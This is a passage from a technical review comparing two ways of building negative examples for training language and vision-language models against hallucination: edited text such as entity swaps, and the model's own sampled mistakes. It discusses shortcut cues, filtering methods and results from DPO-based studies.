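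If invented Japanese people attend Japanese universities in the correct versions but universities anywhere in the world in the wrong ones, the classifier can use that mismatch to identify the wrong versions. Splitting the data by entity can also hide a cue, because if all the sentences about Waseda are in the test set, the classifier can't learn that Waseda appears only in wrong versions.

When the program alters the document instead of the answer, a model's knowledge can give it a different shortcut. In the David Soul example, the rejected answer, Chicago, is the true one. If the program alters every passage, a model can succeed by rejecting whatever answer it remembers, without reading the passage. Mixing in unaltered passages, where the remembered answer is right, keeps this shortcut from working.

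### Removing the cues

A fixed template such as "[person] graduated from [university]" makes the correct and wrong versions identical apart from the name, which removes stock phrases, differences in style and most differences in length. But the names can still differ in type and rarity, and a model trained on one sentence pattern may not apply what it learns to ordinary prose.

A program can keep names from becoming cues by using each one equally often in correct and wrong sentences. For example, the Japanese footballers Muto, Yuto Nagatomo and Kunishige Kamamoto went to Keio, Meiji and Waseda respectively. The wrong versions can put Muto at Meiji, Nagatomo at Waseda and Kamamoto at Keio. Each university then appears in one correct sentence and one wrong one, so its name alone can't be used to tell which is correct. Wu and Wei's Wikidata swaps are similar because they reuse other subjects'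 correct answers, but reuse alone doesn't guarantee equal counts.

Even when the names are balanced, some combinations can still be implausible. If one of the players had grown up in Brazil, a model could reject Keio for him because few Brazilians study there. It would be using general knowledge of the world rather than knowledge of where he studied.

Giving the correct and wrong versions the same average length doesn't stop length from being a cue. Suppose the wrong version is one word longer in nine pairs out of ten and nine words shorter in the tenth. The average lengths are equal, but a rule that always picks the shorter version as correct is right 90% of the time. To remove the length cue, the wrong version has to be the longer one in about half the pairs, though this doesn't remove other cues.

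The text after a swap can also give it away, as when a pronoun no longer fits the new name. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) train models that describe images in *Generate, but Verify*, and end each wrong answer right after the altered phrase because the rest may no longer make sense. In a preference pair, that would make the wrong version recognizable by its length unless the correct version stopped at the same point.

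Another option is to have one model rewrite both versions in its own style, which should hide the difference between a journalist's sentence and a model's edit. But the rewriting model may correct the error or change the claim, and then the two versions no longer differ only in the swapped name. Rewriting also can't hide an odd choice of entity, since a faithful rewrite has to keep the name.

Rewriting a false answer can change its claim. For a separate test, Namjoo and colleagues had a model write false answers in a style typical of true ones, with negations and hedges. A second model compared 111 of these answers with their plain versions and flagged 40 for changing the claim. In early attempts, some false answers became true. Their later prompt includes a warning about this mistake, using the myth that ostriches bury their heads in sand. A rewrite of that myth that opens with "There is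 no head-burying behavior" states the truth. An ordinary paraphrase changes less, so it should fail less often, but someone would still have to check the results.

Ivanov and colleagues dealt with length differently, by keeping the answer the same and changing its context to produce what they call clean twins. For example, an answer that gives the red, green and blue values of a colour is correct if the tool returned all three, but two of the values are unsupported if the tool returned only the green one. Because the same words appear under both labels, neither length nor any other feature of the answer can distinguish the twins.

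They handled "Would you like..." similarly. They reworded the offers in the erroneous answers, then added the same kinds of offer to correct answers and included the tools needed to carry out the offers in those examples.

Clean twins can't remove cues in the altered context, such as an obvious gap in a tool output. They also don't directly form preference pairs, which need two responses to the same prompt. A crossed design with two prompts would solve the second problem. The first prompt contains the real Muto article, with Keio as the chosen answer and Waseda as the rejected one. The second contains an altered article with Waseda in place of Keio, so Waseda is chosen and Keio is rejected. Each answer is then chosen once and rejected once. But this design trains a model to follow the article, so it doesn't help the model recall facts when there is no article.

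The results on *ToolHACE* leave some doubt about whether the corrections removed every cue. ModernBERT-base, a small classifier trained on the corrected data, had an F1 score of 94.6 out of 100 for recognising which answers were wrong and in what way, but only 65.5 for marking the wrong words. (F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms.) The gap may only mean that it is hard to find exactly where an error starts and ends, but remaining cues would produce the same pattern.

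### Filtering with a weak classifier

A program can also delete the pairs that a simple classifier finds easiest. Namjoo and colleagues do this with a procedure called Audit-Prune, which gives each pair the score

$$b_i = \sum_{j \in F_i} |a_j| \, |g_{ij}|$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the difference between the correct and wrong answers on feature $j$, measured in standard deviations, and $a_j$ is the classifier's weight for that feature. $F_i$ contains the features on which the pair follows the overall trend, for example by having more negations in the correct answer. The program deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a set limit. It then restores any deleted pairs that don't push the AUC back above the limit.

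With a limit of 0.53, 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs remained, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. Some categories lost nothing, but only 1 of 10 politics questions and 3 of 16 nutrition questions remained.

An older method called AFLite removes pairs that classifiers can predict from text embeddings. When both methods left the same number of pairs, the AUC was 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after Audit-Prune. But this comparison favors Audit-Prune, because the AUC is based on the same six features that Audit-Prune targets. Embeddings also capture meaning, so AFLite may delete pairs that a classifier predicts using facts encoded in the embeddings.

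To see whether the cues affect training, Namjoo and colleagues trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of nine language and embedding models. They tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and length typical of true ones. With representations from Llama-3.2-3B, training on all of TruthfulQA gave 26.7% accuracy, far worse than guessing. Training on the cleaned set gave 45.0%, while random subsets of the same size averaged 24.2%. The improvement over the full set was statistically significant for five of the nine models. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to style, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the nine.

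This is direct evidence that training on pairs with a cue can teach the cue, at least to a simple classifier. The Llama-based classifier still scored below 50% after the cleaning, so it had probably learned some of the cue from the pairs that remained. A filter can only remove cues that its classifier detects, and these six features don't cover rare names, wrong entity types or names that occur only on the wrong side. A stronger classifier would catch more of these, but it would also delete pairs about well-known facts.

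### The fool rate

The fool rate measures how convincing a wrong completion is by the share of judge models that accept it as correct. Erfanian and colleagues used three small language models as judges, none of which had helped to write the errors. All three judges accepted the error in 57.0% of the completions, and all three rejected it in only 4.6%. Invented imports refer to software packages that don't exist, and a judge can't tell whether a package exists without looking it up. These errors were the most convincing, with an average fool rate of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for the other kinds.

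A dataset can have a high fool rate and still contain cues, because a judge sees one example at a time, while a model in training sees thousands and can learn what they have in common. An answer that ends with "Would you like..." looks natural on its own, but the ending can give away the answer's class if nearly every answer in that class ends that way. The fool rate can reveal errors that are too obvious, but finding these patterns requires a test over the whole dataset.

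Erfanian and colleagues also tested whether harder errors make better training data. They divided their data into easy, medium and hard groups by fool rate and trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples from each group. Their published cut-offs don't quite fit a panel of three judges, but based on the row counts, the easy errors appear to have fooled at most one judge, the medium ones two and the hard ones all three. Exact match was 32.7% after training on the easy errors, 37.4% on the medium ones and 37.7% on the hard ones.

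The training used only the correct completions, and the wrong ones served only to select examples. The result therefore suggests that training is more useful at places in the code where a convincing mistake is possible, but it doesn't show whether convincing mistakes are better negatives.

The benefit is also doubtful. All three groups ended below the 42.8% that the model scored before any training, although their output was closer to the reference character by character. In earlier runs with 16,589 examples per group, the groups differed by less than one point. In a separate experiment on the amount of data, 5,000 examples drawn at random from the same pool gave only 18.7%, at least 14 points below all three groups. Since the groups together make up that pool, a random sample should have scored somewhere between them. This unexplained gap is much larger than the five-point difference between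 easy and hard, so that difference may have little to do with difficulty.

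## The case for making negatives by editing correct text

Keeping cues out of edited text takes work, but editing gives dataset builders a lot of control. The program that makes the error can record which tokens are wrong, so a loss can concentrate on them. A swap that has passed its checks is also false by construction, so it doesn't need the judge that a sampled answer does, and judges miss errors.

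Editing correct text also makes it possible to choose the mix of errors. For example, a program can generate wrong answers that are one-third dates, one-third places and one-third people, whereas a model's own mistakes come in whatever proportions the model makes them.

Editing has the greatest advantage over sampling when errors are rare. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) found noticeable factual errors in 7.2% of the answers that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, gave to their test questions. At that rate, collecting 20,000 wrong answers would mean sampling about 278,000 and having a judge check every one. Editing would need only 20,000 correct texts, and the difference grows as models improve.

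All of this assumes that a model can learn from errors it would not have made itself, which only training results can test.

### Contrastive training for summarisers

Some of the early results come from Cao and Wang (2021), who fine-tuned two summarisers, BART and PEGASUS, on the XSum and CNN/Daily Mail datasets. They added a contrastive term to the supervised loss. This term acts on the model's internal representations of whole summaries rather than directly on their probabilities.

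Each article has a set of correct summaries and a set of wrong ones. The correct set contains the reference and a version of it translated into German and back, which they keep only if it introduces no new name. Let $h_i$ be the representation of summary $i$, an average over its tokens that a small extra network then transforms. For two correct summaries $i$ and $j$, the contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_i, h_j))}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(h_i, h_k))}$$

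where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and the sum runs over all the other summaries in the two sets. The loss falls when the correct summaries become more alike and the wrong ones less like them.

The table shows QuestEval scores after training with each kind of negative. The negatives in the second row are summaries of other articles, so they contain no subtle factual errors.

| Negatives | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/Daily Mail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail |
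|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
| SwapEnt | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| MaskEnt | 33.32 | 50.98 | 33.09 | 51.13 |
| MaskRel | 33.35 | 51.03 | 33.06 | 51.17 |
| RegenEnt | 33.15 | 51.04 | 33.09 | 50.99 |
| RegenRel | 33.22 | 50.96 | 33.16 | 51.16 |
| SysLowCon | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Swapped entities are the simplest negatives to make, yet they raised the QuestEval score in every column and were never more than 0.12 points behind the best method. But the gains are small, and for BART the gains from swaps were not statistically significant. QuestEval is also a rough measure. Its correlation with the share of words that human annotators marked as wrong was only −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/Daily Mail.

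The second row weakens the case for editing, at least on CNN/Daily Mail. There, PEGASUS gained 0.95 points from swaps and 0.82 from unrelated summaries, so most of the improvement didn't depend on wrong names. On XSum, the gains were 0.59 and 0.14. Human raters never compared the swap-trained models with the others. For models trained on SysLowCon, the summarisers' own low-confidence output, they judged 31.3% of the XSum summaries more factual than the baseline's and 7.0% less factual.

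Entity swaps worked best when added to another method. When Cao and Wang combined them with SysLowCon, BART's score on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 51.05 to 51.32, a larger gain than any of the other four combinations they tried produced.

The choice of loss mattered too. Cao and Wang also tried unlikelihood training, which adds $-\log(1-p)$ for every token of the wrong summary, where $p$ is the token's probability. With swaps as negatives, this lowered BART's score on CNN/Daily Mail from 50.94 to 49.77. PEGASUS still improved, but by less than with the contrastive loss. BART probably declined because nearly every token in a swapped summary is correct, especially when the edit is precise, and this loss makes all of those tokens less probable. DPO has less of this problem because both summaries share the tokens before the swap, so their terms cancel in the loss.

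### Swaps and filled gaps in medical and scientific text

In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) compared swaps with mask-and-fill, each at two intensities. The swaps replaced half or all of the names and numbers in a reference summary with items of the same type from the source or from other documents. Mask-and-fill blanked out a quarter or three quarters of the noun phrases and had SciFive, a biomedical language model, fill the gaps. Adams made these negatives for hospital summaries and for abstracts of chemical and biomedical papers, then scored them with a checker trained on scientific claims, where a lower score means a less faithful text.

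| Version of the summary | Chemical | Biomedical | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| A quarter of phrases filled in | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters of phrases filled in | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Half of entities swapped, from the source | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| All entities swapped, from the source | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Half of entities swapped, from other documents | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
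| All entities swapped, from other documents | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

For the papers, swapping entities damaged the text more than having SciFive fill in gaps. Adams attributes this to SciFive making informed guesses, while the swaps were random. For the hospital summaries, the checker gave the original text the same score as a version with every entity replaced, so its scores can't be used to rank the methods there.

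These scores measure the negatives, not what a model learned from them. For training, Adams pooled all the wrong versions with the reference and several paraphrases, then used various rules to pick two correct and two wrong summaries per document. Picking the clearest contrasts, with the least faithful wrong versions, raised a combined faithfulness measure by 0.114 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.128 for picking at random and 0.149 for picking the subtlest contrasts.

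The largest gain, 0.179, came from pairing wrong versions to which the model assigned high probability with correct ones to which it assigned low probability. The reverse pairing gained only 0.083, though the two gains were almost equal on the hospital data. These results don't measure the effect of swaps alone, because the pool mixed swaps with filled gaps and the selection rules also changed which correct summaries were used in training. But they suggest that replacing every name at random makes poor use of the control that editing gives over the negatives.

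Adams found a clearer benefit from putting swapped text in the model's input, where training never has to make it less probable. Before fine-tuning BART to write hospital summaries, Adams trained it to restore corrupted sentences. When the corruption only deleted and reordered words, the later summaries had a hallucination rate of 26.9%, compared with 25.6% for BART without this stage. When the corruption also swapped entities, the rate was 22.3%.

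### F-DPO: correcting preference data and penalising errors

Ordinary preference data can reward false statements. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, an annotator may prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney to the single word "Canberra". Chaduvula and colleagues designed F-DPO, a variant of DPO, to counter this.

They began with about 80,000 preference pairs from the existing Skywork collection and had GPT-4o-mini label each response as factual or hallucinated. They also prompted a language model to rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors. These rewrites are edited negatives, but the errors can be any plausible false claims, not only swapped entities. The balanced dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, in 15,000 both are factual, and in 10,000 both are hallucinated.

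F-DPO makes two changes. Label flipping reverses any pair in which the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one factual. The second change is a penalty in the loss. With $m$ as the DPO margin defined earlier, including the factor $\beta$, the loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma(m - \beta \lambda \, \Delta h)$$

Here $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 if the two responses have the same label. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda$ to 100.

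The slope of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(\beta\lambda\,\Delta h - m)$, so each update weights a pair by $\sigma(\beta\lambda\,\Delta h - m)$. The paper doesn't give a value for $\beta$. If it is 0.1, a common value, a penalty of 100 shifts the margin by 10 and the weights are as follows.

| Margin $m$ reached in training | No penalty | $\lambda = 20$ | $\lambda = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
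| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

The penalty only doubles the first updates. Its main effect is that the updates hardly weaken as the model learns. In standard DPO, a pair with a margin of 5 has almost no further influence. With the penalty, the same pair keeps nearly its full weight. The weight falls to half only at a margin of 10, where the ratio between the two responses' probabilities has grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. A long answer with several errors might reach that margin through small changes to hundreds of tokens. A pair that differs in one name probably never would, so training would push against the wrong name throughout.

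The penalty also removes most of the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues considered important, because pairs that the model already ranks correctly count almost as much as those it ranks wrongly. Likelihood displacement remains possible, since the loss still depends only on the margin. A smaller $\beta$ would reduce all of these effects, and at 0.01 the starting weight would be 0.73.

The table shows the hallucination rate, which Chaduvula and colleagues define as the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The last two columns are for AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions.

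| Model | Untrained | Standard DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, untrained | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
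| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

On the main test, F-DPO beat standard DPO for all seven models. It also beat the instruction-tuned model it started from in every case except Gemma-2-2B, which got worse, from 0.098 to 0.116. Every rate on this test is a multiple of 0.002, which suggests 500 questions. If so, Gemma-2-2B's increase is nine answers and Gemma-2-9B's improvement is two, and either could be chance. Qwen3-8B's drop, from 212 answers to 42, is too large to be chance.

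Standard DPO made five of the seven models worse, but it was a weak baseline because those runs kept the original order of the pairs, which sometimes trained the model to prefer a hallucinated answer. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 0.036 with label flipping alone, 0.032 with the penalty alone, and 0.008 with both. The penalty works without flipping because a pair in the wrong order has a $\Delta h$ of −1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the pair's weight is then about 0.00005, so it has almost no effect on training. Of the five models in this comparison, only Gemma-2-9B had a lower rate with flipping alone (0.064) than with both (0.068).

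None of the experiments leaves out the synthetic errors, so we don't know how much the edited negatives contribute. The results are also open to doubt because GPT-4o-mini both labels the training data and scores the trained models, so a model could score higher by learning this judge's biases. When labelling, GPT-4o-mini was instructed to treat vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated even if they contained nothing false. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human scores on a sample, which suggests the judge is generally reliable but doesn't rule out a bias that training could exploit.

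Some of their own examples show such a bias. One prompt asks for help planning a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The DPO model complied and scored 1.0 for factuality, with the explanation that its response promoted illegal and unethical acts. The F-DPO model refused and scored 9.0. Part of the improvement in factuality scores may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

Qwen3-8B's result is the most striking and perhaps the least typical. Before training, its hallucination rate on the main test was more than twice that of the older Qwen2-7B, and the judge found nearly half of its answers unhelpful. On AlpacaEval, its rate was only 0.017 before training and rose to 0.030 after F-DPO. Something about the main test, such as its answer format, may have made the untrained model look worse than it was. The AlpacaEval rate fell for four of the seven models and rose for three.

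Chaduvula and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on 500 TruthfulQA questions, where the score doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. The share of questions on which the model ranked the true answer first rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO, but fell to 47.2% with standard DPO and to 39.3% with SFT on factually correct answers. A second measure, which allows several true answers per question, rose from 0.357 to 0.531 with F-DPO. If the gain came mostly from the correct answers, SFT on them should not have lowered the score. However, TruthfulQA scores depend partly on the form of an answer, and this test covers only one of the seven models. The published results also probably contain a mistake, because the columns for two different multiple-choice measures are identical in every row.

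### Editing one atomic fact at a time

*SFAD* comes closer to pure editing. Chen and colleagues break each response into atomic facts, the smallest claims a reader could check, and store each one as a subject, a relation and an object. They then replace the object with another entity from the source, distort a number or reverse the relation, and turn the altered facts back into fluent text.

The chosen response is a paraphrase of the original if the original was faithful, or GPT-4o's correction if it wasn't. Paraphrasing should make it harder for the model to learn from surface patterns, but it is somewhat less precise than editing.

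This procedure produced 18,000 pairs, which Chen and colleagues call ConFide. They added 18,000 more from ConFiQA, an existing dataset of conflicts between a passage and a model's stored knowledge, and used DPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on the combined set. They did not train the much larger Qwen3-14B, which determines the final text. In *SFAD*, the small model has its usual role of speeding up the large one by drafting tokens for it to accept or reject, but it also corrects the large model. When their predictions for the next token differ greatly and the small model's confidence is high, the program raises the large model's scores for the tokens to which the small model gives high probability.

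With this help, Qwen3-14B's exact match rose from 53.9% to 85.1% on TriviaQA and from 41.8% to 52.2% on HotpotQA, another question-answering benchmark. On XSum, its AlignScore rose from 72.9 to 87.4. The edited pairs can't account for all of these gains. AdaCAD, a method that compares the model's predictions with and without the source and needs no training, reached 82.1% on TriviaQA and 85.8 on XSum. It helped much less on HotpotQA, where it reached 45.6%.

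On 200 held-out examples of knowledge conflict, the small model followed the source more often and answered from memory less often after DPO on ConFide than after DPO on ConFiQA. This supports editing atomic facts, but the test examples came from LLM-AggreFact, which also supplied 12,000 of ConFide's 18,000 pairs. Because the comparison changes the whole dataset, it also can't separate the effect of swapping entities from the effects of altering numbers and reversing relations.

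### Editing pictures as well as words

For models that describe images, an editor can change the picture. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes EMPO, which uses an image generator to remove 30% of the objects that the instruction and answer mention, or replace them with plausible alternatives. GPT-4o-mini alters the same entities in the instruction, along with their attributes and relations.

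EMPO sums three DPO losses. The first is the usual comparison between a correct and a wrong response. The second compares the probability of the correct response given the real image with its probability given an edited one, and the third does the same for real and edited instructions. A text-only equivalent would compare the probability of the Keio sentence given the real Muto article with its probability given an article that names Waseda instead. Because the answer is the same in both cases, its wording can't serve as a cue, as with the clean twins in *ToolHACE*, but flaws in the edited input can. Wu and colleagues found that instructions rewritten by GPT differed in style from the originals and hurt performance, so they required both versions to have the same sentence structure.

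EMPO also uses the location of the error directly. It multiplies the log-probability of each entity token by $\alpha$ and that of every other token by $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, for example, a token in "Keio" would count four times as much as one in "graduated".

Wu and colleagues report that, compared with DPO, EMPO reduced hallucination rates by 85.9% on Object HalBench and 49.8% on MMHal-Bench. However, the wrong responses in its training data are not entity swaps. For one dataset, the image model generated them from the edited image and instruction. For the other, a stronger model ranked pairs of answers that the image model had generated. The results are therefore stronger evidence for editing the input and weighting entities than for editing the answer.

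Their table of earlier methods gives weaker support for edited answers. LLaVA-1.5, the 7-billion-parameter model that they trained, had a sentence-level hallucination rate of 52.3% on Object HalBench. POVID, which trains the same model on errors written by GPT-4V, lowered the rate to 40.4%, while RLAIF-V, which uses ranked answers from image models, lowered it to 8.5%. The gap is large, though the methods differ in other ways, including RLAIF-V's repeated rounds of training.

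### Correct names in a false sentence

A summary can get every entity right and still be false. The Muto article reports a claim that Chelsea's interest in Muto had nothing to do with the club's £200 million sponsorship deal with Yokohama Rubber. In one of the negatives in *SFAD*, the move is "a direct result" of the deal. The player, the sponsor and the deal are all correct, so a model that had learned only to check names would accept the sentence. Errors without a wrong name are common, since only a little over half of the misrepresentations that Cao and Wang's annotators marked involved named entities.

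Defenders of editing can answer that a program can change relations too, as *SFAD* does when it reverses one. Cao and Wang's results offer some support. MaskRel and RegenRel, which target relations, scored higher than MaskEnt and RegenEnt in six of eight comparisons, though never by more than 0.17 points. Relation edits are also harder to control. Replacing Keio with Waseda doesn't change the grammar, but reversing "is not connected to" removes a negation, and reversing "is connected to" adds one. If most of the relations in a dataset are positive, the wrong versions will contain more negations than the correct ones, and a model can use that as a cue.

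Relation edits don't help with omissions, which Adams found among the serious errors in automatic hospital summaries. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis may contain no false words, so the loss would have no wrong token to target. A program could make negatives with omissions by deleting sentences, but they would be shorter than the correct versions.

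## The case for using the model's own mistakes instead

The usefulness of an edited error depends on how well the editor guessed what the model gets wrong, while the model's own answers show its errors directly. Supporters of on-policy negatives also argue that training can barely lower the probability of an error the model would never make, and that text edited by another system differs from the model's own in style as well as accuracy.

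Work on using a model's own mistakes began with text. In 2023, FactTune sampled several answers from a model, ranked them by factual accuracy and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. Also in 2023, EVER had a model check and correct its sentences as it wrote them. Most of the recent evidence comes from models that describe images.

### How much probability there is to remove

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Muto studied at". It gives the correct answer, Keio, a probability of 30%, and it gives two wrong answers, Waseda and Vitesse Arnhem, 60% and 0.001%. (For simplicity, each name counts as one token.) Eliminating Vitesse Arnhem would improve the model's accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, while eliminating Waseda could correct more than half of its answers.

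The DPO loss measures each response against its own starting probability, so it doesn't reflect this difference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, cutting either name's probability to a hundredth of its starting value adds 0.46 to the margin and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.49. If Vitesse Arnhem is the rejected name, the loss can fall this far while the model still answers "Waseda" 60% of the time.

However, DPO also acts on the correct name. A model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Where the two responses diverge, the DPO loss raises Keio's score and lowers the rejected name's score by the same amount, leaving the other scores unchanged. The table shows the probabilities after each of the two scores has moved by 1.

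| Rejected name | Waseda | Keio |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% |
| Vitesse Arnhem | 40% | 54% |
| Waseda | 19% | 72% |

In this example, training against the absurd negative helps because it raises the probability of the correct answer, but training against the model's own mistake reduces the error by twice as much. A real network may gain less from absurd negatives, since it can take the shortcut of learning to reject football clubs, which leaves the probability of Waseda unchanged.

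This is a good argument against implausible swaps, but it favours any error to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not the model wrote it. If an editor happens to choose Waseda, training on that swap has the full benefit.

### Correct answers the model would never write

The best-known mathematical argument for on-policy data is about the correct answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* starts from the objective behind DPO, which is to maximise

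$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is a reward for good responses, and the KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. If the trained model gives some probability to a response that the reference almost never produces, the fraction inside the logarithm is very large, and the divergence grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero. The paper concludes that DPO can never teach a model such a response.

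Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, make the same point with the formula for the best possible model under this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training can only reweight what the reference model already produces. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 for everything else. Training multiplies the correct response's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This raises an initial probability of one in a thousand to 96%, but raises one in a billion to only about 0.002%.

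"Never" is too strong, however, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. The divergence is therefore always finite, and training with a small enough $\beta$ can reach any response. Whether a response is on-policy depends on how probable it is compared with the alternatives, since even a response the model wrote can have a tiny probability. If a model writes 100 tokens and gives each a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

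The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. OPA-DPO, the method in the first paper, samples descriptions from an image model and has GPT-4V correct them with as few changes as possible. It runs SFT on the corrected descriptions and on reference descriptions to make both likely, then runs DPO with the model's original descriptions as the rejected ones. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned something that wasn't in the picture when tested on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images.

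| Training | AMBER hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| SFT only | 23.2% |
| DPO only | 22.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.6% |

DPO alone hardly changed the probability of the corrected descriptions. It moved the model an average of 0.039 from its starting point, measured as KL divergence per token over 200 heavily corrected descriptions. The SFT step moved it 0.276, and the DPO that followed added little. The trained model also mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures (47.9%, down from 51.6%), so some of the improvement comes from mentioning fewer objects overall. But DPO alone caused the same loss of coverage, so that doesn't explain the advantage of adding SFT.

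Yu and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They sampled five descriptions per prompt from LLaVA-1.5-7B and used a trained classifier to pick the cleanest as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. On Object HalBench, 13.7% of the resulting model's descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. When they replaced the chosen descriptions with reference answers from the dataset, the rate was 24.3%.

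In both studies the model wrote every rejected response, and only the source or treatment of the correct one varied, so neither study compares the model's own mistakes with edited ones. The results do suggest a better way to build entity swaps, by taking a correct answer that the model wrote and changing a name in it. Both responses would then be in the model's own words up to the swap, and training would not have to make a journalist's sentence probable.

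### A proof about the most likely error

Yu and colleagues also argue that off-policy training does not remove a model's most likely error. In their proof, they analyze a single next-token prediction under the ordinary supervised loss rather than DPO. They compare the most likely wrong token with a correct token that isn't the training target, and conclude that the gap between them never narrows.

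The last step of the proof contains a sign error. The update subtracts a quantity already proved to be zero or positive, so the gap can narrow but not widen. Suppose the model gives "Waseda" 60%, "Keio" 30% and "Japan's" 10%, and the training text reads "Japan's Keio University". One large training step lowers the scores of "Waseda" and "Keio" by 0.6 and 0.3 and raises the score of "Japan's" by 0.9. The probabilities become 41%, 28% and 31%, so Waseda's lead over Keio falls from 30 percentage points to 13.

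The analysis still supports a weaker claim, that training on one correct wording won't lift a different correct wording above the error. If the steps are small, Waseda's lead over Keio shrinks but never reverses. "Japan's", the word in the training text, can overtake both and eventually will, so the analysis doesn't rule out displacing an error with a correct answer from elsewhere. The weaker claim is a reason to train against the error directly, but an edited negative with the same wrong name would do that too.

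### Whether the style or the error matters

The argument from style is easier to test, because a program can rewrite a model's sentences while keeping its mistakes. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on SENTINEL, their method for training image models on sentences the models wrote themselves.

SENTINEL builds its pairs one sentence at a time. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description, and a parser lists the objects in each one. Two object detectors look for those objects in the picture. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. SENTINEL ignores objects on which the detectors disagree. It pairs a clean sentence with a hallucinated one, adds a clean sentence to the description and repeats. Peng and colleagues intervene early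 because they found that one invented object makes others more likely later in the description.

They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 8,600 such pairs with DPO, using only the paired sentences in the loss. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench, and the hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 35.5% to 14.6%. General ability didn't suffer, with the score on VQAv2, a test of questions about images, going from 78.5 to 78.4.

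Peng and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite both sentences of every pair and repeated the training. The rate on Object HalBench was 4.8%, only half a point worse than with the original sentences. The score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, dropped more, from 32.6 to 31.3, which is close to the untrained model's 31.1. Unfamiliar style therefore seems to matter little for reducing errors, though it may limit other benefits. Because GPT-4 rewrote both sentences, the test doesn't cover pairs in which only one sentence has an editor's style. Such pairs create a shortcut cue and are the more common problem with edited negatives.

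The choice of context mattered more than the rewriting. When the program built up its descriptions from hallucinated sentences instead of clean ones, the rate after training was 14.3%. This suggests that in entity-swapped examples, the text before the swapped name should be correct, as it normally is.

These results may not carry over fully to text. The picture is in the prompt, so a model can avoid errors by using it more carefully, which a model that answers from memory cannot do. Object detectors also provide easily obtained labels, which don't exist for universities or dates. The training and the main tests both concern whether objects are present. On HallusionBench, which also tests other visual mistakes, accuracy rose only from 46.9% to 47.6%.

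### Hallucinated translations

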